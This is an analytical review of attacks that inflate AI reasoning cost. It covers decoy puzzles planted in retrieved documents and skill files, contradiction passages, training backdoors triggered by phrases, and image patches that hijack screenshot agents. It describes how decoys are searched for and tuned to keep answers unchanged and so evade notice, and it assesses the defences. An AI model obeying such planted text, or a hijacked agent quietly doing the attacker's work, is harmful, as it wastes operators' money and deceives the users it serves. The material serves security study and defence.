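Some attacks add work to a task without making the task harder. ExtendAttack, from 2025, replaces characters in an ordinary request with numerical codes that the model must decode before starting. The model can still answer correctly. Attackers can also use persona prompts to ask the model to play a character who doubts and rechecks everything, which encourages the kind of hesitation that Wang and colleagues' search rewards.

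BadThink and BadReasoner, also from 2025, require control over the model's training, which an ordinary customer of a commercial service does not have. The attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger phrase with needlessly long reasoning. The model then behaves normally until the phrase appears in a prompt. In BadReasoner, repeating the trigger makes the reasoning longer, so the attacker can choose an increase small enough to escape notice. These backdoors mainly threaten people who download a model or training data from a source they can't check.

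### Cheap to write, expensive to answer

Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both argue that these attacks are dangerous because a prompt costs very little to write and a great deal to answer. The prompts are clearly cheap to produce. At the illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens used earlier, one run of Wang and colleagues' search would cost roughly $13, assuming 60 queries of 8,817 tokens each. A solver can prepare a puzzle in under a minute, and a contest problem costs nothing. Reusing one prompt would be cheaper still, but a provider could recognise the repetition and return a stored answer. Liu and colleagues reward variety partly to prevent such defences. Without that reward, their model wrote almost the same puzzle every time.

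The second half depends on who pays for the answer, and under per-token billing the attacker does. A ReasoningBomb response of 18,759 tokens costs about $0.47 at the same price, so an attacker who sends five such prompts a minute would pay the provider roughly $3,400 a day. That may not cover the whole burden, since a long response takes up more memory than its price reflects, as explained earlier. But honest customers with long mathematics or programming tasks create the same imbalance, so a provider that serves them has to plan for it anyway.

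A flat subscription gives the attacker much more leverage. The start-up in the earlier example charged $20 a month and paid $13.50 for a subscriber's 600 normal requests. If the subscriber sends 600 zebra puzzles instead and each uses 31,029 tokens, the cost is about $470. A token allowance would limit this cost, but a message limit wouldn't, because the attacker sends no more messages than a normal subscriber. An allowance of 420,000 output tokens, which covers the 600 normal requests, is enough for only 13 puzzles, at a cost of about $10. However, subscribers can't tell in advance how much hidden reasoning a question will need, so an honest user with a few hard questions could also run out unexpectedly.

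A business that offers a free chatbot on its website is even more exposed. It may pay for each token while visitors pay nothing, and an attacker who has used up one allowance may be able to return as a new visitor. Liu and colleagues similarly assume that a determined attacker will spread the prompts over several accounts.

Limits on requests per minute fail for a related reason. Li and colleagues take ten requests a minute as a typical limit on commercial services. If a normal response takes 7 seconds, a customer sending requests at that rate has about one running at a time. GPT-5.5 took an average of 478 seconds on the zebra puzzles, so the same rate would keep about 80 running at once. This also helps explain how five requests a minute could overwhelm a 16-accelerator server. A limit on simultaneous requests, or on tokens per minute, would restrict the attacker far more than a limit on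 requests per minute.

Liu and colleagues simulated the effect on other users with a server that handled one request at a time. When 10% of the requests were attacks and responses could reach 32,000 tokens, the attacks took 64% of the computing time and halved the number of normal requests the server completed. The normal requests were SimpleQA questions, which need very little work. If a fraction p of requests are attacks and each takes a times as long as a normal one, the attacks take up pa/(pa + 1 − p) of the time. The simulated result implies that a is about 16, the same as the SimpleQA factor in the table. The attacks' share would be about 33% if users asked questions like those in SimpleBench, and about 15% if they asked contest mathematics. A service whose customers mostly ask simple questions would therefore lose the largest share of its computing time, but it could also set a low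 maximum output with the least harm.

Lowering the maximum to 4,000 tokens cut the attacks' share of computing time in the simulation from 64% to 27%. But a cap also cuts off reasoning on legitimate requests. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, accuracy on basic problems fell from 72% to 44% under a limit of 1,024 tokens. Limits on each account's tokens and simultaneous requests avoid some of that harm, because a customer can still use a large allowance on one hard problem. These limits work by making the attacker pay or wait, so they offer much less protection when the attacker's problem arrives through an innocent customer's account.

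## Puzzles planted in documents, code and skill files

An attacker can run up a company's AI bill without an account there if the company's system reads outside material. A customer-service chatbot may look up web pages before it answers, and a coding agent reads the files in the project it works on. An attacker who can edit such a page or file can plant a decoy problem in it. Whenever a user's question brings that page into the context, the model may work on the decoy as well as the question, and whoever runs the chatbot pays for both. The attacker pays nothing per reading. A token limit on each account works against the victim, because the extra tokens use up the victim's allowance.

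### How OverThink works

OverThink, an early attack of this kind, appeared in February 2025 and had been heavily revised by September 2026. It assumes the attacker can change some of the content an application retrieves, but can't see the model's internals and usually doesn't know what the user will ask.

Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens a model writes for question q with document z in its context. The attacker looks for a decoy d that maximizes the average of R(q, d + z) while keeping the answer to q the same as it would be with z alone. A wrong or strange answer would lead someone to inspect the document, and the attack would then stop working.

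In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars, and the application retrieves an encyclopedia article about Mars missions. With the original article, the model wrote 384 reasoning tokens and replied that nobody has landed there. With a decoy at the top of the article, it wrote 10,624 reasoning tokens, nearly all of them about an unrelated calculation, and gave the same reply.

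Simple puzzles can make better decoys than very hard ones. Across three reasoning models, simple Sudokus drew an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad drew only 8,923. The researchers' explanation is that a model keeps going when it can check each small step, because it goes back and tries something else after a failed check. On an Olympiad problem, it often can't determine whether a step is right, so it has less to act on and stops sooner. This fits the finding in *SMTrap* that models wrote more on logic puzzles that caused more conflicts in a conventional solver.

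For most tests, the researchers used exercises on small Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between a few states and collects a reward at each move. The model has to estimate how much reward each state leads to, which takes a lot of easy arithmetic, and every line can be checked.

Two puzzles of the same type can draw very different amounts of reasoning, so the attack includes a search for the better ones. The attacker can run it in advance with a made-up question and document:

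1. The program tries each puzzle on a reasoning model several times, because the token count varies from run to run, and averages the logarithm of the counts. The logarithm keeps one freakishly long run from dominating the score.
2. It shows some of the high-scoring puzzles to a second language model, which writes new ones along the same lines.
3. It scores the new puzzles, adds them to the collection and repeats.

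The user never asked for the puzzle, so the planted text has to give the model a plausible reason to solve it and keep the solution out of the reply. OverThink makes a trivial detail of the answer, such as one extra word, depend on the puzzle's result. The model may still not solve the puzzle. In one trace, it rejected a calculation as an inappropriate way to settle a murder mystery and judged the case on the story alone. In another, it skipped the calculation because it would take too long and assumed a result.

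The attacker can plant the decoy as a general text or a tailored one. A general text fits any document, so one version can go into thousands of pages. A tailored text presents the puzzle as part of the document's subject, which takes more work but makes the puzzle harder to remove. Tailored texts lengthened reasoning more in the researchers' averages, although the researchers write that general texts do. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, GPT-5 wrote about 3,600 reasoning tokens with a general text and 13,600 with a tailored one. The search raised these figures to 11,900 and 15,500. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 3,200 and 6,800 before the search and 6,300 and 12,800 after it.

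### What the decoys cost

The largest test used a general text on nine models, with 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD (questions about short encyclopedia passages) and 150 from MuSR (long stories that require deduction). OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, gave these results:

| Questions | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Factor | Accuracy, normal and attacked |
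|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100%, 100% |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91%, 95% |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 34%, 30% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 56%, 64% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 74%, 72% |

The model solved the same puzzle each time, so the attack always added a similar number of tokens, between about 6,400 and 7,300. The increase ranged from 6-fold to 46-fold mostly because some of the real questions needed much less reasoning than others. OverThink's most quoted result, the 46-fold increase, comes from questions that o1 could answer with almost no reasoning.

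Here too, the bill rises by a smaller multiple when the request already contains a long document. At the illustrative prices used earlier, an average SQuAD request would rise from about half a cent to 19 cents, or 34-fold. A FreshQA request includes over 7,000 tokens of retrieved text, so it would rise from 5 cents to 22 cents, about fourfold. The extra cost is 17 or 18 cents in both cases, so a thousand readings of the planted page would cost the business running the chatbot about $170 to $180 extra.

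The effect was less consistent in other models. On SQuAD, reasoning grew 39-fold in Gemini 2.5, 20-fold in GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, and 13-fold in Mistral's reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also grew 20-fold on SQuAD, but on the MuSR stories it rose only from 310–440 tokens to 600–710, apparently because the model largely ignored the decoy.

The paper's headline figures come from different models and settings. The abstract gives a 13-fold increase on FreshQA, which is o1's result with the general text, and a 12-fold increase on MuSR, which is o4-mini's result on the object-placement stories. The conclusion gives a 27-fold increase on FreshQA, which is GPT-5's result with a tailored and optimised text on a smaller sample. The unrounded figure of 27.7 assumes that GPT-5 normally wrote 560 tokens, as the body of the paper says, but the results table lists 640, which would make the increase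 24-fold.

Someone who plants text in a public page can't know which model will read it, so the attack is more useful if it transfers between models. Text tuned on o1 lengthened reasoning 18.1-fold on o1, 12-fold on DeepSeek-R1 and 6.2-fold on o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Text tuned on DeepSeek-R1 lengthened it 10.5-fold on that model and 11.4-fold on o1. Text tuned on o1-mini lengthened it 16.8-fold on o1-mini but only 2.9-fold on o1. An attacker would probably do best to tune the text on a large model, although three models are a small sample.

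The researchers also tried decoys inside images, which lengthened reasoning up to 2.7-fold, and compared older with newer models, which wrote more under attack.

### Why a strong direct prompt does little here

ReasoningBomb's trained puzzles drew 18,759 tokens on average when an attacker sent them directly, but they had almost no effect when planted in documents. OverThink tested them in the documents for FreshQA questions, and o1's reasoning rose from 920 tokens to about 1,100, which the paper reports as a 1.12-fold increase. OverThink's own text raised it to 13,500 in the same test.

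Liu and colleagues designed ReasoningBomb for attacks in which the user submits the puzzle as the request, so solving it is the model's task. When the same puzzle appears in a retrieved document, it is unrelated to the user's question, and nothing in it explains why the answer should depend on it. The puzzles also made o1's answers worse. Accuracy fell from 100% to 80%, and the score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 50%, so o1 often wrote about the puzzle without reasoning much longer. CatAttack, which adds short distracting phrases, increased o1's reasoning only slightly more, to 1,610 tokens, and did the same damage to the answers.

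Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, sending OverThink's general text to ten models as a direct prompt. It drew 7,928 tokens on average, less than half of ReasoningBomb's figure. Results varied widely between models, with 58 tokens from Kimi K2, 1,067 from DeepSeek-R1 and 31,498 from MiniMax-M2. On GPT-5, however, OverThink's text drew 11,301 tokens, more than any version of ReasoningBomb did.

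They also count the text's length as a weakness, since its 1,355 input tokens drew only about six times as many output tokens. That ratio matters little for a planted text, because the victim pays for the input too. A test in one setting is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength in the other, and a defence that works in one may never have been tested in the other.

### Does the answer really stay the same?

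Users usually notice that something is wrong from the answer, so how long a planted decoy survives depends on whether the attack preserves the answer. This matters little in the direct attacks of the previous section, where the attacker discards the answer. OverThink scores answers on two measures using a language model as judge, with people correcting the scores for the second. Accuracy is the share of answers that make the correct claim. Contextual correctness is 1 if the answer deals only with the user's question, 0.5 if it mixes in material from the decoy, and 0 if it deals only with the decoy.

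By the second measure, nearly all answers in the nine-model test stayed on topic, and the lowest score was 93%. On the murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini's from 60% to 50%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 36% to 46% on object placement. If the 150 MuSR questions were split evenly among the three kinds of story, each of these percentages is based on 50 questions. A 10-point difference is then only five questions and could easily be chance. A 14-point fall is harder to dismiss but still not conclusive. Grok's fall from 100% to 90% on 100 SQuAD questions is very unlikely to be chance.

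Stronger versions of the attack reduced answer quality more. When the planted text was tailored and optimised, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on FreshQA fell from 90% to 80%, and its contextual correctness fell from 100% to 80%. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 86%, but its contextual correctness fell to 90%. An attacker who wants the longest reasoning may therefore have to accept some odd answers.

"The same answer" is also a looser standard than it sounds, because the judge doesn't penalize a reply that may contain an extra word from the puzzle. In the Mars example, the attacker's tailored text even included a sentence for the model to use as its answer, which counted as correct because it was true. The attacker could presumably have supplied a false sentence instead.

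At the illustrative speed used earlier, the attack would also increase o1's reasoning time on a SQuAD question from under 2 seconds to 74 seconds. This delay would be less noticeable on a task that normally takes several minutes.

### Contradictions in a searchable collection

A decoy puzzle has nothing to do with the user's question, so a defender can look for that mismatch. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by planting a passage about the question. It attacks retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and places the best matches in the model's context.

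The planted passage offers three statements about a figure the user wants, each with a plausible justification. It also says how many of the three are true, but its evidence supports a different number. The two can't be reconciled, so the model keeps trying. A program then rewrites the passage in different styles, tests each version on the target model, and keeps those that lengthen the reasoning and still rank high enough for the search to find them. The contradiction causes most of the added reasoning, and the change of style causes a smaller part. Adding a fourth conflicting statement raised DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning from 7,446 tokens to 8,460.

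Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models on 200 questions from each of HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two question sets that require combining facts from several documents. Average reasoning length grew by a factor of 5.3 to 24.7. Qwen-Plus on HotpotQA had the largest increase, from 2,252 tokens to 55,665, and GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue had the smallest, from 970 to 5,164. When they calculated the factor for each question and then averaged, the results ranged from 12.7 to 43.5.

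The second method gives easy questions more weight. If one question goes from 100 tokens to 2,000 and another from 2,000 to 6,000, the factors are 20 and 3, which average 11.5. But total consumption, which determines the bill, grows only 3.8-fold.

Accuracy rose in every case. DeepSeek-R1 went from 35% to 69% on MuSiQue and GPT-5.1 from 51% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues preserved the answer partly by supplying it, since they put the correct figure into the passage alongside two wrong figures close to it. Without the passage, the model may not have had the correct figure, so the gains don't show that the extra reasoning helped.

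The attack is also practical in fewer settings because the attacker has to predict each question, know its answer, and prepare a separate passage for it. The search retrieved the planted passage every time, but each passage had been written for the question the researchers then asked. A general OverThink text needs none of this preparation. *CODE* therefore suits questions that many people ask in nearly the same words, such as how many countries belong to an organisation.

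It is also harder to tell how much of the extra reasoning is wasted. Some is the right response to a source that contradicts itself, since a careful person would stop to check it too. An increase from 2,252 tokens to 55,665 is hard to justify that way, but a defence that simply taught models to ignore contradictions could make them worse at judging evidence.

### Coding agents and skill files

A coding agent reads far more than a chatbot does, and strangers wrote much of what it reads. Besides a project's code and the README file that introduces it, the agent may load skill files. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The agent sees a short description of every installed skill, and when one seems relevant, loads the full instructions and follows them.

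People share skills much as they share software. Public registries and marketplaces host tens of thousands of them, according to *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026). *SkillGate* (2026) describes a February 2026 campaign that placed 1,184 malicious packages in the ClawHub registry, about a fifth of the skills listed there. The packages stole passwords and other credentials. They weren't made to run up costs, but they show that an attacker can distribute malicious skills in large numbers.

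OverThink's designers planted decoys in README files, program code and skill files, with 30 tasks for each and the same number of clean tasks for comparison. Most of the tasks were to write small Python programs, such as a blackjack game. The researchers prepared the decoy once, on a different model and document, and reused it throughout. These are average tokens per task:

| Agent and model | Type of token | Normal | README file | Program code | Skill file |
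|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Reasoning | 186 | 729 | 752 | 795 |
| | Output | 2,657 | 8,955 | 7,471 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning | 225 | 319 | 253 | 622 |
| | Output | 2,495 | 6,464 | 5,314 | 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | Reasoning | 722 | 8,716 | 7,269 | 9,175 |
| | Output | 182 | 403 | 1,398 | 389 |

Skill files worked best on all three agents, lengthening reasoning 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode. The abstract mentions increases of up to 17-fold on coding agents, but no average in the results is that high. Agents probably give a skill more weight than a README because they are designed to follow skills.

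The reasoning figures alone understate the effect on Codex and Claude Code, because both agents tended to solve the puzzle by writing programs, which count as output, rather than working through it in words. A skill file added about 600 reasoning tokens and more than 7,000 output tokens to an average Codex task. Both agents' output grew about fourfold. The researchers call the effect of README files and program code on Claude Code negligible, which is roughly true of its reasoning, but its output more than doubled in both cases. OpenCode worked through the puzzle mostly in its reasoning, which grew from 215 tokens to 9,693 in one run on the blackjack task.

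Every program passed its unit tests, the short automatic checks that a programmer writes to confirm that code works. Each task had three tests, which covered what the user had asked for but not the side effects. The agents left behind extra files unrelated to the game, and the decoy's result could decide a small visible detail of the program, such as a colour. A programmer who only ran the tests would see nothing wrong, but reviewing the changes would reveal an unexplained script full of arithmetic about states and rewards.

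*SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) makes the task itself longer instead of adding a puzzle. Its program rewrites a genuine skill so that the agent has to do more of the same kind of work: extra rounds of checking, longer reports, and summaries that grow at each step. The program tries 15 such strategies, picks the one that uses the most tokens, and revises it five times based on how the agent reacted. Everything in the rewritten skill is on topic, so a filter that looks for irrelevant puzzles would find nothing.

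The tests covered 50 real skills with one task each, on Claude Code and Codex with two models apiece. Total consumption in the most expensive run grew 5.4- to 10.1-fold on average, depending on the model. The medians were lower, between 4.0 and 6.1, because consumption rose far more on a few tasks, including one where it grew nearly 76-fold. On one very simple task, GPT-5.5's cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41. These factors can't be compared directly with OverThink's figures for reasoning, because they count input as well as output, and an agent rereads its whole context at each step.

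The reported figures also somewhat overstate the attack's effect. For each task, Zheng and Chen divide the highest consumption from about 20 attacked runs by the average of three normal ones. An agent's consumption varies from run to run, so the highest of 20 is partly luck, and an agent using the same skill again would probably consume less. In their control test, five more rewrites without feedback raised the average factor across the four models from 5.8 to 7.2. Five rewrites with feedback raised it to 7.7, so most of the gain came from having more attempts.

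The agents usually finished the work. Completion rates, as judged by a language model, rose slightly on three of the four models and fell from 94% to 88% on GPT-5.5.

*OTora* (2026) describes a third approach for agents that can browse the web. A short planted text leads the agent to a page that the attacker controls and that contains a laborious problem. The agent then returns to its original task and completes it correctly. This lets the attacker use a long problem even though the places where they can plant text are often too small or cluttered for one.

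### Guardrails, filtering and paraphrasing

OverThink tested three kinds of defence on MuSR stories. Guardrails are programs that screen a model's input for dangerous or manipulative text. Filtering uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to keep only the parts of the document relevant to the question. Paraphrasing uses a model to reword the document, in the hope that the decoy will no longer work.

| Planted text | Defence | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
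|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| General | None | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| General | Any of three guardrails | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| General | Filtering | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| General | Paraphrasing | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Tailored | Filtering | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Tailored | Paraphrasing | 820 | 40% | 100% |

The guardrails (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard) flagged nothing. They look for signs such as forbidden topics and strange strings of characters, and a Markov decision process looks like an ordinary homework problem. A detector built for this kind of attack, which Liu and colleagues tried on ReasoningBomb, flagged 10% of OverThink's texts when they were sent as direct prompts.

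After filtering, the general text still produced long reasoning, and no answer was correct or even on topic. The filter had apparently kept the puzzle and removed the story, perhaps because the planted text says that the question depends on the puzzle. With the tailored text, filtering brought reasoning below its normal length, but accuracy was only 30%. (The paper's discussion gives 40% in one place, but it also describes a loss of about half, which fits 30%.) The puzzle was so closely tied to the story's facts that filtering it out probably removed some of them too.

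Paraphrasing worked better than the researchers' summary suggests. After paraphrasing, the tailored text still raised the token count from 540 to 820, but with the general text the model wrote less than half its normal amount. The researchers call the remaining increase from the tailored text substantial and conclude that the defences were largely ineffective. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy from the normal 60% to 50% with the general text and 40% with the tailored one. Rewriting every retrieved document uses tokens too, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

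These results support only rough conclusions. The researchers didn't run the defences on clean documents, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to the filter or the paraphraser rather than the attack. They also give no undefended result for the tailored text, so it's impossible to say how much reasoning the defences saved. All the accuracies are multiples of 10%, which suggests a small sample. The 100% accuracy for the undefended attack looks wrong, since no model in the larger test got more than 74% on any MuSR task with the general text planted.

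Zhang and colleagues tested gentler measures against their contradictions on HotpotQA. Some were instructions to be brief, keep each step to a few words or stay within a token limit. These helped most where the attack had lengthened reasoning most. Qwen-Plus fell from 24.7 times its normal reasoning to about 3 times, with accuracy between 79% and 84%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 21 times to between 8 and 15. A filter that scores passages for trustworthiness before the model reads them cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to 5.3 times normal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only from 10.4 times to 8.4. No measure brought any model below twice its normal consumption.

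Developers can also turn down the reasoning effort, a setting that some providers offer. OverThink raised o1's reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940 at low effort, and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. The attack added about half as many tokens at low effort, although it still multiplied reasoning by about 14, compared with 13 at high effort.

OverThink suggests two further defences but doesn't test them. One is to monitor the reasoning itself, where the decoy is easy to see, although only the provider can read hidden reasoning in full. The other is to use only the user's question to decide how much reasoning to allow, before the model reads any outside content. An attacker who controls only the document couldn't influence that decision. But an easy-looking question about a difficult document would get too little reasoning, and the system couldn't correct this without trusting the document.

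## Images and screens that lengthen reasoning or cause loops

An attacker can also use an image to make a model do extra work. Verbose images, described earlier, made captions about eight times longer by delaying the stop token, but anyone reading the captions could see the extra length. Most leading reasoning models now accept images, so an image might instead make a model write thousands of reasoning tokens that the user never sees. An agent that works from screenshots processes a new image at every step, often one that includes content from strangers.

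### Two places to stop

A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning, a marker that ends the reasoning, the answer, and then a stop token that ends the output. Verbose images delay the stop token, so on a reasoning model they would mainly lengthen the answer. To lengthen the hidden reasoning, an attacker has to delay the end-of-reasoning marker or give the model more to work out before it writes that marker.

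An attacker who has an open model's weights can calculate how changing each pixel in an image affects the probability of any token, including the marker that ends the reasoning. To lengthen the reasoning, the attacker mostly needs to change the target of an existing image attack so that it delays this marker. Si and colleagues delayed the marker with text suffixes, and the same approach should work with pixels.

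On a closed model, the attacker can neither make that calculation nor read the trace. A picture prepared on an open model often has little effect on a closed one. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) gives this limited effect and the heavy computation that pixel-level methods need as reasons for trying a different kind of image attack. An attacker could still try one picture after another and keep those that raise the reported number of reasoning tokens. The attacker could also put something in the picture that the model will stop to interpret, such as writing or an odd diagram.

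### Longer output from altered pixels

The pixel-level attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly aim to increase the length or cost of the whole output. Hidden Tail comes closest to concealing the extra work. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as making small changes to an image so that the model continues its output with special tokens that the user doesn't see. Special tokens are control markers that software usually removes before displaying an answer, but the model still has to generate them one at a time. They are filler added to the answer rather than hidden reasoning, and the attack doesn't need a model that reasons. A provider should be able to detect it fairly easily, since normal answers don't contain hundreds of control markers.

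Ni and colleagues' attack, from September 2026, alters the picture and the prompt together. It changes each colour value in the picture by at most 8 levels out of 255. The attack builds the prompt from phrases about visual details, positions and the whole scene, which encourage the model to keep describing. The attacker needs an open model's weights to prepare the picture, but can then submit the picture and prompt through an ordinary interface.

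On BLIP-2, delay rose more than 36-fold and energy use rose 32.7-fold, compared with more than 4.6-fold and 5.3-fold on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Neither model reasons before answering. BLIP-2 normally writes very short captions, which probably explains much of the difference, as it did for BLIP in the verbose-image tests. Very few of the long outputs were repetitive loops, so a filter for repeated text would miss most of them. Ni and colleagues also found that the effect could not be explained by the picture alone, the prompt alone, or a longer neutral prompt.

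The attacker has to write the prompt as well, so they can't just put this pair on a web page for someone else's model to read. Like other prompts that attackers send directly, it mainly threatens services that don't charge the sender for each token, as Ni and colleagues note.

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lengthens replies by putting small patches on a picture, covering at most 5% of it. The attack leaves the prompt unchanged and doesn't use the model's weights. It measures the length of each reply, then combines and varies the patches that drew the longest ones. A second stage makes the patches fainter while keeping the reply long.

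These are the increases in delay for the two attacks. The ChronoPatch results for open models are from MS COCO, a standard collection of photographs:

| Attack | Model | Reasons before answering? | Delay, attacked ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint image and prompt | BLIP-2 | No | 36.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 4.6 |
| ChronoPatch | BLIP-Large | No | 1.5 |
| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | No | 1.5 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Depends on the version | 2.4 |
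| | InternVL3-8B | Not by default | 3.9 |
| | GPT-5 | Yes | 2.25 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 1.82 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Optional | 2.29 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of increases for the open models of 48% to 293%, although LLaVA's increase was 47%. InternVL3 had the 293% increase. Its replies averaged 1,022 tokens when the limit was 1,024, and about two-thirds of their four-word sequences were repeats. This is drift, and the size of the increase mostly reflects how far the limit was above a normal reply of about 244 tokens. BLIP's captions grew from about 23 tokens to 30, which is an increase of about a third. The paper reports 48% for BLIP, perhaps because Xing and colleagues averaged the percentages for individual images.

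The results on commercial models are more relevant to hidden reasoning. With at most 500 queries to each service, the attack raised the token count by 81.5% on GPT-5, 42.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Xing and colleagues used the providers' totals and didn't separate reasoning from answers, so the extra tokens could be either, though they could have checked this in the usage reports. Delay grew more than length on all three services, especially on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where tokens rose 1.4-fold and delay rose 2.3-fold. Variation in server load could explain some of this, although the researchers sent normal and altered requests in random order to reduce its effect.

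Finding such a picture uses a lot of computing too. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the first stage took an average of 961 queries per picture, and the resulting attack added about 535 tokens to a normal reply of 403. If each query used only the normal 403 tokens, the search would use about 387,000, and the picture would have to be submitted more than 700 times to waste that many. Larger models were harder to attack. Within 500 queries, the search pushed the reply to its maximum length for 92% of pictures on the smallest Qwen3-VL model but only 36% on the largest.

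*ChronoPatch* also suggests that verbose images got much of their strength from altering the whole picture. When Xing and colleagues restricted that method to the same small area, it made BLIP's captions only 4% longer. In the original experiments it had lengthened them about 32-fold, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

Ordinary image processing weakens the patches' effect but does not remove it. Compressing, blurring, resizing or simplifying the picture reduced Qwen3-VL's extra length from 111% to between 45% and 68%. Penalising repetition shortened the attacked replies by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3, but it also changed 94 of 100 normal replies on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3. A provider using this penalty would therefore change the answers many honest users receive.

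### Pictures with distracting content

Kumar and colleagues measured reasoning separately, in a small test with 15 ordinary images and 15 altered ones. They paired simple questions, such as what a person should know about cats, with a picture of the subject. The altered versions changed the artistic style or added labels, comparisons or small tasks. One cat picture imitated an abstract art movement and included basic facts about cats in Swahili. The method requires no access to the model and no search over pixels.

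| Model | Reasoning tokens, ordinary image | Reasoning tokens, altered image | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,400 | 3,800 | 2.7 |

All three models reason before answering, so this is direct evidence that a picture can lengthen hidden reasoning on commercial systems. With so few images, though, one or two unusual runs could noticeably change an average. The researchers didn't score the answers for correctness. Instead, they compared the answers with those for the ordinary images in wording and meaning, and found similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.83, where identical texts score 1. Good answers to such an open question can differ a lot, so these scores don't show whether a user would notice anything wrong.

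Some of the extra reasoning also makes sense. A person who saw Swahili text on a picture of a cat might well work out what it said before answering a question about the picture.

### Why text has worked better so far

OverThink's text decoys raised reasoning by as much as 46-fold, but from a baseline of only 160 tokens. The picture questions already took 900 to 1,400 tokens, so the same increase of about 7,000 would multiply their reasoning by only 6 to 9. The pictures also added fewer tokens, about 1,100 on GPT-5, compared with 3,000 for a general text decoy on FreshQA and 13,000 for a tailored one.

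Another difference is that the text decoys contained long calculations and a reason why the answer depended on them, while the altered pictures mostly contained details that the model could describe or ignore. The researchers also didn't run their decoy search on the pictures.

Turning a strong text decoy into a picture doesn't work well. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, placed four of OverThink's prompts on road photographs and asked models for a driving decision. Kimi-VL and a version of Qwen3-VL, which reason before answering, took 0.95 to 1.12 times their normal response time. Gemma 3, which has no separate reasoning stage, took 2.4 to 3.8 times as long as normal. Prompts from ThinkTrap had almost no effect on any of the three.

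Signs that Han and colleagues designed for driving scenes did much better. On the same 100 photographs, their main sign made Kimi-VL 4.5 times slower and Qwen3-VL 3.5 times slower. Writing in a picture can therefore lengthen reasoning considerably if the model can read it and connect it to the task. OverThink's prompts ask the model to solve a puzzle before it uses a document, but a driving decision doesn't involve a document. ThinkTrap tunes an exact sequence of tokens, which a model probably doesn't recover from a photograph of the words.

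Researchers also usually tested the pixel attacks with low output limits, which partly explains the small increases reported for images. If a model normally writes 403 tokens and has to stop at 1,024, no attack can lengthen its output more than about 2.5-fold. A legible puzzle that suits the question, tuned by counting reasoning tokens, might lengthen output considerably more than the pictures of cats and apples.

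### Agents that act on what they see

An image can influence an agent's actions, as well as the text it writes, when the agent operates a computer through screenshots. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) made faint changes, which they call malicious image patches, to a desktop wallpaper and to a picture in a social media post. When an agent built on the open model Llama 3.2 Vision captured a patch in a screenshot, it stopped working on the user's task and wrote one of two short programs the researchers had chosen. One opened a pornographic website, and the other, 33 tokens long, overloaded the computer's memory.

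The researchers then took patches they had prepared on a range of tasks and screens and tested them on new ones. The agent wrote the exact program every time when it always chose its most probable token, and in 75% to 90% of attempts with ordinary random sampling. The attack requires the model's weights, however, and a patch prepared on three Llama 3.2 models failed on a fourth.

The memory program exhausts a resource, but it doesn't make the model do much work. A patch that made the agent wait or scroll might add more work, because the next screenshot would contain the same picture and the agent might well do the same thing again. Suppose the patch hijacked 89% of the agent's steps, the rate for the memory program on the wallpaper with random sampling, and the agent worked normally in the rest. A ten-step task would then take about 90 steps. Aichberger and colleagues didn't test such a patch,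 and an agent that remembers its recent actions might stop repeating them.

A command that the model writes may also fail to take effect. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed similar patches from the screenshot to the final effect in 600 trials on five open models. The model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5% of trials, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and it changed the computer as intended in 20.3%. That last rate ranged from 55.8% on one model to zero on another. When the researchers moved the patch away from the position they had prepared it for, it failed in all 96 attempts.

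Some of the failed attacks in those trials may still have made the agents do unnecessary work. One agent often inspected the page repeatedly without acting, and another repeated clicks or clicked in the wrong place. The researchers recorded whether the command took effect, not how many steps or tokens the agents used. These agents may also behave this way on other pages.

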